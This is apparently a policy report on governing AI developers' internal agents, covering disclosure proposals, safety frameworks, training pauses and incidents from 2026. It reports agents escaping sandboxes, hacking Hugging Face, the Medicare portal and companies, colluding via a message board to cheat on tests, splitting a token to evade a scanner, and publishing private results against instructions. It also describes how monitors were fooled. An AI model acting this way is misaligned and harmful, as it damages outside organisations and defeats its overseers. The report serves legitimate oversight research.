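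The board in this example approved a model and a policy rather than an individual request, since it could hardly review every request in a company running tens of thousands of agents. Precise wording in the policy therefore matters a lot. If the policy had allowed agents to do "research coding", the team could have given its agent write access without asking anyone whether training code needed stricter treatment.

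### Logs of all use and safety cases for training

Steven Adler makes a simpler proposal that needs no new board. AI developers would log all internal use, analyse the logs and follow up on problems. In *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, he compares AI developers to a laboratory that tests new pathogens and has to monitor its containment constantly because a leak could harm people outside. He advises readers to assume that a company cannot see all the ways its models are used internally unless it specifically says otherwise.

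As models become more capable, Adler expects companies to need controls that cover all internal use and, in the most urgent cases, can intervene while the agent is still working. Some developers have since moved in this direction. Anthropic checks agents' actions on its main internal platform before they take effect, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. Both companies adopted these measures voluntarily and could drop them. A legal duty would bind them as well as developers that never adopted such measures.

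OpenAI has proposed a rule for an earlier stage. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to set out their safety measures in a structured document before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards its successes. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases eventually, but does not think they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability.

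IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes an OpenAI proposal under which several senior managers, such as the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and any of them could veto the run. Performance reviews would hold the managers in charge of the run accountable for the safety case and any incident. If nobody acknowledged an urgent safety alert in time, the run would pause automatically. The company would also track where it had used a model's output, such as in training data, so that it could undo the effects if the model turned out to be misaligned.

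OpenAI's guidelines also call for records of agents' activity that nobody can alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In the example above, they would apply to the model in training but not to the agent that edits the training code, even though the agent's mistakes could ruin the run.

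OpenAI has since partly closed this gap. It says a model now needs a safety review to move from isolated research to internal use, and another to move from internal use to release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that once a model is in internal use, employees can give it access to more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code and its infrastructure. A review before internal use is close to Stix and colleagues' first recommendation. The main difference is that they would leave the decision to an independent board, while OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board may be involved.

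OpenAI also has a "Control Room" that can stop research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. An emergency plan agreed with a government would have to settle whether anyone outside OpenAI could give that order.

### What developers should disclose

Regulators can demand reports on internal use without knowing what to ask for, so Charnock and colleagues drew up a list of questions in four categories. The table gives example questions from each category, the sensitive information an answer might reveal, and their suggestions for protecting it.

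| Category | What the developer would disclose | What this might reveal | How to protect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on tests of AI research skills; the share of internal computing they use | Research strategy or an upcoming model | Tell auditors and regulators first and publish after a short delay; give summaries of computing use |
| Usage | The tasks agents do; how long they work without human steering; how much of their work on training code an expert reviews | Methods that competitors could copy | Publish general descriptions and give details to trusted third parties |
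| Safety mitigations | What safeguards exist; how the company has tested them; results of tests for misalignment | Weaknesses that an attacker or a misaligned model could exploit | Publish a redacted account and send details through secure channels |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how staff report incidents; how often the company reviews its rules | Poor internal controls | Publish a summary and let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

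Charnock and colleagues argue that some safety measures need more secrecy than others. A description of how a company trains a model to behave well will rarely help an attacker, but a description of the system that catches bad behaviour might, so they would not accept security as a reason to withhold both. They also admit that confidentiality cannot solve every problem. A company with weak controls may not want a regulator to know about them, and may avoid examining its own practices closely so that it has nothing bad to report.

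Under this proposal, a company that cannot answer every question should give priority to four. It should say how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards the internal models have, which worrying behaviours it looks for and how it would respond, and what percentage of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. If that percentage fell from 100% to 40% in a few months, a regulator would know that agents had gained much more freedom over training code, even without seeing the code.

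The company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its internal use changed significantly. A change could be defined as significant if it invalidates the previous safety case. A report could then be short if little had changed. Charnock and colleagues would still have companies report every new kind of privileged task, in case a company wrongly assumed its old safety case covered it.

Outsiders cannot easily verify such reports without access to the company's systems. This is one reason for embedded assessments, which give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues think developers still have little incentive to mislead, because regulators could later hold their written statements against them. This seems too optimistic, because a false statement about an internal model may never be discovered.

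### Objections

Strict controls cost money and slow research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that tighter security in OpenAI's research systems caused significant costs and delays, and that expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Stix and colleagues argue that tripwires spare a company most of the burden until a model shows signs of danger. Charnock and colleagues expect reporting to be expensive mainly at the start, while companies list their internal models and set up procedures, but they have not analysed the costs.

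A developer that accepts these costs alone may also fall behind its competitors. OpenAI has used this point to argue for common standards, citing the competitive disadvantage of pausing its own training in September, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But its proposal does not settle how to enforce the standards or what role governments would play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

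Another objection is that a company will not oversee itself properly. The company would employ the Deployment Team and appoint the board. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that even an outside board may fail if someone can overrule or disband it, and cite the aftermath of decisions by OpenAI's previous board. OpenAI's proposed vetoes have a similar weakness. Requiring several managers to agree is safer than relying on one, but they all work for the same company and may face the same pressure to finish the run.

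The other industries avoid much of this problem because a public agency makes the approval decisions. An AI regulator could take over the most consequential approvals, such as the first time a company lets agents change training code, and leave routine ones to the company's board. It would need technical staff to judge the evidence, much of which would still come from the company.

Rules can also become outdated when the next model arrives. Charnock and colleagues note that the two benchmarks they recommend may soon be too easy to tell the best models apart. A test for scheming might also miss a model that is better at hiding it. Charnock and colleagues would update their list of questions over time, and Stix and colleagues would keep testing models and reviewing permissions after approval. In its November proposal, OpenAI wants developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before a model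 crosses each new capability threshold. It would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between developers, InfoCom reports.

Rules about permissions apply however capable the agent is, so they should stay useful longer than rules about particular tests. But a more capable agent can do more damage with the same permission, so a regulator would still have to review periodically which permissions need approval.

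### Four questions that divide the three positions

Whether to leave internal use to developers, apply the customer rules or write separate ones depends largely on four questions.

There is little reason to regulate internal agents more strictly than customers' agents unless internal agents cause more serious harm. If they do, the choice of rules depends on whether the harm comes from missing safeguards, which the customer rules could restore, or from permissions that those rules do not cover.

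People also disagree about whether developers restrain themselves. The case for giving them discretion is much stronger if they limit their own agents even when this slows them down, and if outsiders can confirm that they do.

It is also unclear whether current law already applies to a model that no customer uses. If it does, regulators may need better enforcement more than new rules. Otherwise, both parity and a separate regime will require legislation.

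Finally, the case for separate and stricter rules depends on how much of a burden they would impose and who would benefit. Even a dangerous gap may not justify a rule that stops safety testing or that only the largest developers can afford. A rule that imposes little burden could be worthwhile even if serious incidents are rare.

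## Whether internal agents have proved more dangerous than customers' agents

In 2026, AI developers' agents broke into systems belonging to other companies and the Australian government while no customer was operating them. These cases confirm that a model can harm outsiders before anyone can buy it. They are much weaker evidence that internal agents are more dangerous than customers' agents in general, because most of them happened in tests for which the developer had deliberately switched off safeguards, and nobody has comparably counted incidents among customers' agents.

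### METR's assessment of four developers

The most systematic evidence is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which dates from a few months before the best-known attack. It assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving.

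METR assessed whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It examined their means (which harmful actions they could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

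METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when the results were easy to check, but were much worse at stealth and strategic judgement. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to finish it. The companies' monitoring caught many such cases, though its quality varied. A METR researcher who spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving agent disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, which are roughly equivalent to a model's chain of thought.

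METR did not find that agents could hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 25 cases that involved both overreach and deception. The agents did not effectively disable monitors or erase evidence from the logs in any of these cases, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. That is reassuring only if the company monitors its agents and acts on what it finds.

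The companies could withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of their non-public information, and could redact or anonymise that information, but they could not veto METR's report. METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It accepts no payment for risk assessments, although developers give it model access and usage credits. These conditions probably made the report milder, since companies have more reason to remove embarrassing evidence than reassuring evidence. The report also covers only internal agents, so it cannot establish whether customers' agents are safer.

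### Attacks during security tests

In July, OpenAI was testing how well two models could find and exploit software weaknesses. One was an internal research model that a few staff used and OpenAI did not plan to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the models ran without the cyber safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI uses for customers.

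Agents escaped the test environment and looked for the answers on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 server workers in Hugging Face's live service, gained the equivalent of administrator access to one of its computing clusters, downloaded four private code repositories, and took credentials and some internal data. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data.

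METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board. They found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. This suggests that the agents were trying to raise their score, not to harm Hugging Face, though the company still had to clean up after an intrusion.

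Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed this publicly the next day, eight days after the attack ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to act. On 27 June, an alert led staff to agents misusing an internal service during the same kind of test, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. When OpenAI discovered on 5 July that agents had taken administrator control of that service, it shut the service down. It restarted security tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later. The outside investigators examined only events from 7 to 13 July, so the account of the earlier warnings is OpenAI's own.

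OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found that Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations across six of them. In the tests, Claude was told to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

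The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the system was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. It had suspected that it was on the real internet but persuaded itself otherwise. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

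All three models had their usual safety training, so none was a helpful-only model, but they ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic normally provides with its released models. The earliest breach was in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then hadn't noticed anything.

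Anthropic considers the breaches "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software and settings around the model. This is a fair description of the open connection, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which had identified its target as a real company.

Google disclosed a similar case on 18 September. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that, during a security test, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies, which it treated as within the test's scope. Soares does not make clear whether the model was on sale, which safeguards were off or how long Google took to disclose the breaches.

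### The Medicare portal

The agents in these tests were all told to attack something. The agent that entered an Australian government portal on 18 June had the more ordinary task of researching public spending on medicine. According to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), the statistics site of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused the agent some of the information it sought. The agent got around the restriction, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. The government said the agent had not accessed individual medical data, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patient records.

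The model was unreleased, and the best evidence is that OpenAI was testing it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports OpenAI's statement that the breach happened during an evaluation, and TechRadar describes an internal capability evaluation. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, was less precise in his apology to an Australian parliamentary inquiry, which referred to "internal training and evaluation", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). But he was apologising for visits to several government websites, and some of the other visits may have come from training runs. Nothing suggests that the Medicare agent was doing everyday work for OpenAI.

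It is unclear which safeguards this agent lacked. OpenAI's technical report says only that research workloads, including training and evaluation, often run without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products.

OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August while reviewing its agents' past behaviour. It emailed a public government mailbox on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September. He criticised the delay and wanted to know why the government's systems had missed the intrusion.

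Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training. He said this let the company report a later intrusion to the New South Wales government within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. If so, a monitor that raises an alarm can shorten the delay in reporting an intrusion from months to days, even when a test requires a model that doesn't refuse requests.

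Like the Medicare agent, other agents have turned a search for information into an attack. Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website* describes two cases from late May that the nonprofit research lab Transluce identified. An OpenAI agent looking for photographs of a historic tuberculosis treatment centre tried to break into a University of New Mexico digital library, failed, and flooded the university's server with requests. Another probed Data USA, a public statistics site, for weaknesses after a query failed. These cases are less dramatic than the Hugging Face attack, but they may be more relevant to everyday internal use, because staff often ask agents to find information and rarely ask them to hack anything.

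### Tests, training runs and everyday work

The table sorts the main cases by what the developer was doing with the agent.

| Case | Model's status | Safeguards switched off | Harm to outsiders | Delay before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety and capability tests** | | | | |
| Hugging Face, July (OpenAI) | An internal-only model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells | Cyber filters, customer system prompts, automatic review | Intrusion into live systems; stolen credentials, code and some data | 8 days after the attack ended |
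| Three organisations, from April (Anthropic) | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Filters and monitoring; safety training stayed on | Stolen credentials, access to live data, malicious code on 15 systems | Over three months for the earliest |
| Three companies (Google) | A Gemini model, release status unclear | Unclear | Unauthorised access | Unclear; disclosed on 18 September |
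| Medicare portal, June (OpenAI) | Unreleased | Unclear | Non-public files opened and files written to a server | 84 days to the government, 97 to the public |
| **Training runs** | | | | |
| Use of strangers' Hugging Face credentials, May (OpenAI) | Models in training | Unclear | Unauthorised use of other people's accounts | About three months |
| **Everyday internal work** | | | | |
| Results posted on GitHub (OpenAI) | Unreleased; OpenAI later withdrew it for a time | Unclear | No known damage to outsiders | At least 10 weeks |

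The training runs had nothing to do with hacking. On 8 May, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. The agent tried to break into an internal service to reach them and failed. By 26 May, other agents had got onto the internet and were creating a repository on Hugging Face with credentials that strangers had accidentally exposed.

The GitHub case is the closest to everyday work. Transformer reports that an unreleased model, which OpenAI's staff were using internally, published benchmark results it had been told to keep private. The other main evidence on everyday work is the more than 20,000 actions that Anthropic's monitor blocked in August, though that figure doesn't show how many of them would have harmed anyone.

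Each kind of use needs different rules. Security tests can't keep all the customer safeguards, so they need strong isolation and someone watching for agents that escape. In training, developers also need to find tasks that are impossible or that reward cheating. Everyday work can usually keep the customer safeguards.

### What privileged access contributed

Privileged access can mean weaker safeguards or wider permissions, and there is clearer evidence that the weaker safeguards add danger. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would try to compromise infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the system prompt and surrounding software that customers get could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked.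 Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked what Claude did.

These findings support parity wherever a developer can leave customer safeguards on. Both companies have an interest in the findings, though, because they imply that the companies' products are safe. OpenAI also chose its test after it knew what had gone wrong, and agents might misbehave in other ways. An independent evaluator should repeat the experiment on new tasks before regulators rely on the hundredfold figure.

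Wider permissions are a weaker explanation for what happened in Anthropic's tests. The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to the company's sensitive systems or customer data, so in that respect Claude had less access than many customers' agents. It reached its victims over the open internet, as a customer's agent could.

OpenAI's agents did benefit from being inside the company. Many research workloads shared one set of credentials for an internal service, and agents that should have been working separately used the shared credentials to exchange messages. On 19 July, agents also took administrator control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

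The tests were partly at fault. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A test without impossible tasks might have produced far fewer escapes. But customers also ask for things that can't be done, such as a report based on a file that no longer exists, so better tests won't fix an agent that responds by breaking into other systems.

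Training adds a danger specific to developers, because an agent that cheats undetected in training can pass the habit on to every later copy. OpenAI found that some agents had earned rewards in training after probing or exploiting the systems around them, and that this behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. That model's training also overlapped with agents' use of the first message board in May. OpenAI thinks this kind of experience probably made the idea of an unofficial message board more obvious to agents in July.

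This is a good reason for separate rules on training, but no agent in these incidents misused the permissions that supporters of such rules worry about most, which are permission to change its successor's training code and to launch a training run. The argument for human approval of those actions still depends mainly on how much damage they could do.

### Harm from released models

Released models have also helped cause serious harm. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In November 2025, it reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the same product against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. These attacks had a comparable number of victims to the 2026 cases, and the attackers intended harm.

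Customers' agents can also overstep without a malicious user. In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he told it not to make changes.

The known record therefore doesn't show that internal agents have done more harm overall. Far more people can misuse a released model, but a developer can run a more capable model with fewer safeguards. The internal cases are more worrying in one respect, because hundreds of agents turned a test into an attack without anyone asking them to target a real company. If a model that was better at hiding what it did behaved the same way, METR's reassurance about active investigations would matter less, because the company might not know there was anything to investigate.

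### Why nobody can compare the rates

Calculating an incident rate requires a count of incidents and a count of the tasks in which they could have happened. Anthropic's review comes closest to providing such a rate, with six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that rate is for security tests in which Claude had orders to attack, lacked the usual filters and could have obtained internet access, so applying it to the agents that write Anthropic's code would be a mistake. The share of actions that Anthropic's internal monitor blocks is not a substitute either, because one task can involve thousands of actions and a blocked action may be harmless.

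Incident counts are also incomplete. Anthropic searched its test records only after OpenAI's disclosure, and OpenAI is still reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. More internal cases came to light in the summer of 2026 partly because developers had started looking. When a customer's agent causes damage, the customer may not report it or may never realise the agent was responsible. Neither developers nor researchers have published an incident rate for all internal use or for all customer use.

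Even a reliable rate per task would not show which use causes more harm in total. Suppose internal agents break into an outside system once in 10,000 tasks and customers' agents do so once in a million. If customers run 100 times as many tasks, both groups will cause the same number of break-ins. Internal agents would still warrant stricter controls per task, particularly if their break-ins were more serious.

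A fair comparison of internal agents and customers' agents would count the same events in both groups, such as an agent entering a system without permission, and record how many tasks each group attempted. It would report tests, training and everyday work separately, and grade incidents by the harm they caused. Reviewers would have to search both groups' records equally thoroughly, perhaps by taking random samples of each.

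Such a study would have to be large. If reviewers find no incidents in a sample, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below three divided by the sample size. To show that customers' agents break into outside systems less often than once in 23,500 tasks, they would need to check about 70,000 tasks and find no break-ins. A developer already holds far more records than that, but it would need to protect customers' privacy during the review.

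Experiments could then separate the causes. In a simulated company, an evaluator could give the same model the same tasks with and without customer safeguards, and with narrow and wide permissions. The results would show how far customer rules could reduce the problem.

Investigations of real incidents should record the same facts. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out which models and safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but narrower ones could publish the basic facts sooner. Google's case and the Medicare breach would be much more useful as evidence if the public knew which safeguards were active.

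## Whether developers have restrained themselves and who can check

In 2026 OpenAI withdrew a popular model from its own staff, though no law required it to, and twice stopped training other models. These decisions slowed OpenAI's own research, which supports the case for letting developers govern their internal use of AI. But OpenAI acted only after its models had misbehaved or shown dangerous abilities, and it decided for itself when to resume. Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the company.

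### What the safety frameworks require

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, which sets out the risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. All three cover some internal use.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover an internal model if Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks of serious misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this threshold. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days from its determination to publish an analysis, so its staff may already be using the model when the public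 learns of the risks.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the analysis is adequate and what to do with the model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, usually hear of the decision afterwards. They must approve it only if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies already create.

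Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires an assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new model's first external deployment. If the model could seriously help someone carry out a cyberattack, Google must reduce the risk of misuse before release, but the framework expressly does not require this for internal use. Models that are very good at AI research need safeguards before both release and "high-risk internal deployment", though not before further development. Google DeepMind (2025) had already extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployments of such models.

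Google's distinction makes sense if the main danger is a malicious user and the company trusts its staff. It fits less well with the incidents of 2026, in which agents used their hacking skills on outsiders without any user asking them to. Google's separate threshold for stealth and situational awareness could catch some of these agents, but it could miss a model that is good at hacking and poor at hiding.

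OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older than the other two. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to leadership. A critique from the time, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the attention to misalignment during internal deployment. But it called the framework a weak commitment because it generally did not specify how confident OpenAI had to be in its safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment.

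| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a review of an internal model** | Anthropic's finding that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, or large-scale autonomous research | A move from isolated research to internal use, under rules OpenAI described in November 2026 | High-risk internal deployment of a model that has reached a threshold for AI research or misalignment |
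| **Who decides** | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Google's own governance bodies |
| **Whether use must stop** | Anthropic must delay highly capable models in two situations that depend on its competitors, and may pause in others | Staff are expected to pause a monitored activity if they cannot clear a top-priority alert within 30 minutes | Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable before the high-risk deployment |

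All the decision-makers in the table work for the company. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the framework's newest version, calls the framework's governance section thin and its external accountability limited. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists.

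The frameworks also let a company take its competitors' conduct into account. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk does not rise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Google may treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. This is reasonable for some products, because withholding a dangerous capability from customers prevents little harm if criminals can already get it from another company's model. But competitors' conduct is a poor reason to loosen controls on internal agents, because equally weak controls at a rival do not reduce the harm to a hospital whose records an agent steals.

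### A model withdrawn from OpenAI's staff

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and given it to its staff for limited use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model behaved when it met an obstacle.

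One test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI's model found a better schedule for shrinking the adjustments made at each step. It was told to post the result only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub. Its sandbox, an isolated environment, was meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published the result.

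OpenAI meant to keep the work private and quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one in which a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, built on OpenAI's work. Another company was testing Claude on the contest.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It told the user it was doing this to get around the scanner. OpenAI concluded that checking each action separately was not enough, since a series of acceptable steps can lead to something nobody would have approved.

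OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue.

The company then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines under its user's account and tried to enter other employees' machines without good reason. In another, it ran a command to stop every process it was allowed to stop. The low rating fits the results better than the behaviour, since the attempts to enter colleagues' machines failed and the command timed out.

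OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. One weakness is that the monitor alerts the user, who wants the task finished. For sensitive actions, a second person should decide whether to continue, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key lock.

OpenAI published its account on 20 July, at least 10 weeks after the GitHub posting, according to Transformer. Transformer also points out that OpenAI had celebrated the model's mathematics two months before publishing the account, without mentioning the misbehaviour. An OpenAI employee known as Roon wrote that it boded well for safety that the company had taken down "a well loved system" even though this slowed its own progress. That is fair, but OpenAI's account does not give the length of the withdrawal, so it is hard to judge how much progress the company gave up. The leak had also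 exposed OpenAI's own research, which gave the company a selfish reason to act, so the episode is little evidence of what it would do if only outsiders stood to lose.

### The pauses in training

OpenAI did not apply the lessons from this model to all of its research in time. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not monitored every test in which a model used tools. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped before the Hugging Face attack.

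Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from working in research clusters if they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 18 August, it disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring.

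When OpenAI disclosed this, it was delaying its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many other projects were also waiting because they did not yet meet the new security standard. Most of them involved hacking or Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment research when moving projects to the more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, rated Astra as the company's first model with a critical level of hacking ability, which meant it needed stronger safeguards.

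The new monitoring software inspects the model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. This is a change from June, when on-call staff let a test continue after an alert. If both steps take their full time, an agent still has an hour to act, which is as long as the GitHub model needed to find a way out.

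OpenAI paused a second time after a model in training escaped on 20 September. The model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. Its August work had evidently not made containment reliable. By November, OpenAI was training frontier models without live internet access and using teams of its strongest models to look for ways to escape. It had also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

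The pauses cost OpenAI considerable time, though it has not published how much. Monitoring also required 20% more computing, which would mean roughly 2,000 extra chips if the monitored work ran on 10,000. A company that cared only about speed would probably have paused and monitored less.

Still, it's hard to tell how much of OpenAI's restraint was voluntary, because by August the company had attacked a well-known business, and lawmakers, journalists and customers were watching what it did next. The GitHub withdrawal is better evidence of voluntary restraint because it came before this attention.

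### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once made a firmer promise. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, reports in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version of the company's policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that promise on 24 February 2026.

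Anthropic argues that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this had not yet happened. Critics, including Zvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, object that people had relied on the promise when making important decisions. Both points are reasonable, but Anthropic's argument is about long, one-sided pauses in development. It gives developers little reason to avoid promising that they will stop using a particular agent internally until it is fixed.

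The current policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It must wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, which Anthropic must match. Anthropic added in April that it might pause in other cases.

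A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, automated research is a plausible cause, and further acceleration seems likely. METR later estimated that Anthropic was making about two years' progress in one, which comes close to this second criterion. But METR's plausible range was wide, and the policy lets Anthropic judge whether the threshold has been met. Anthropic must have outsiders review its Risk Report only if a model meets this threshold and the report's public version omits important information.

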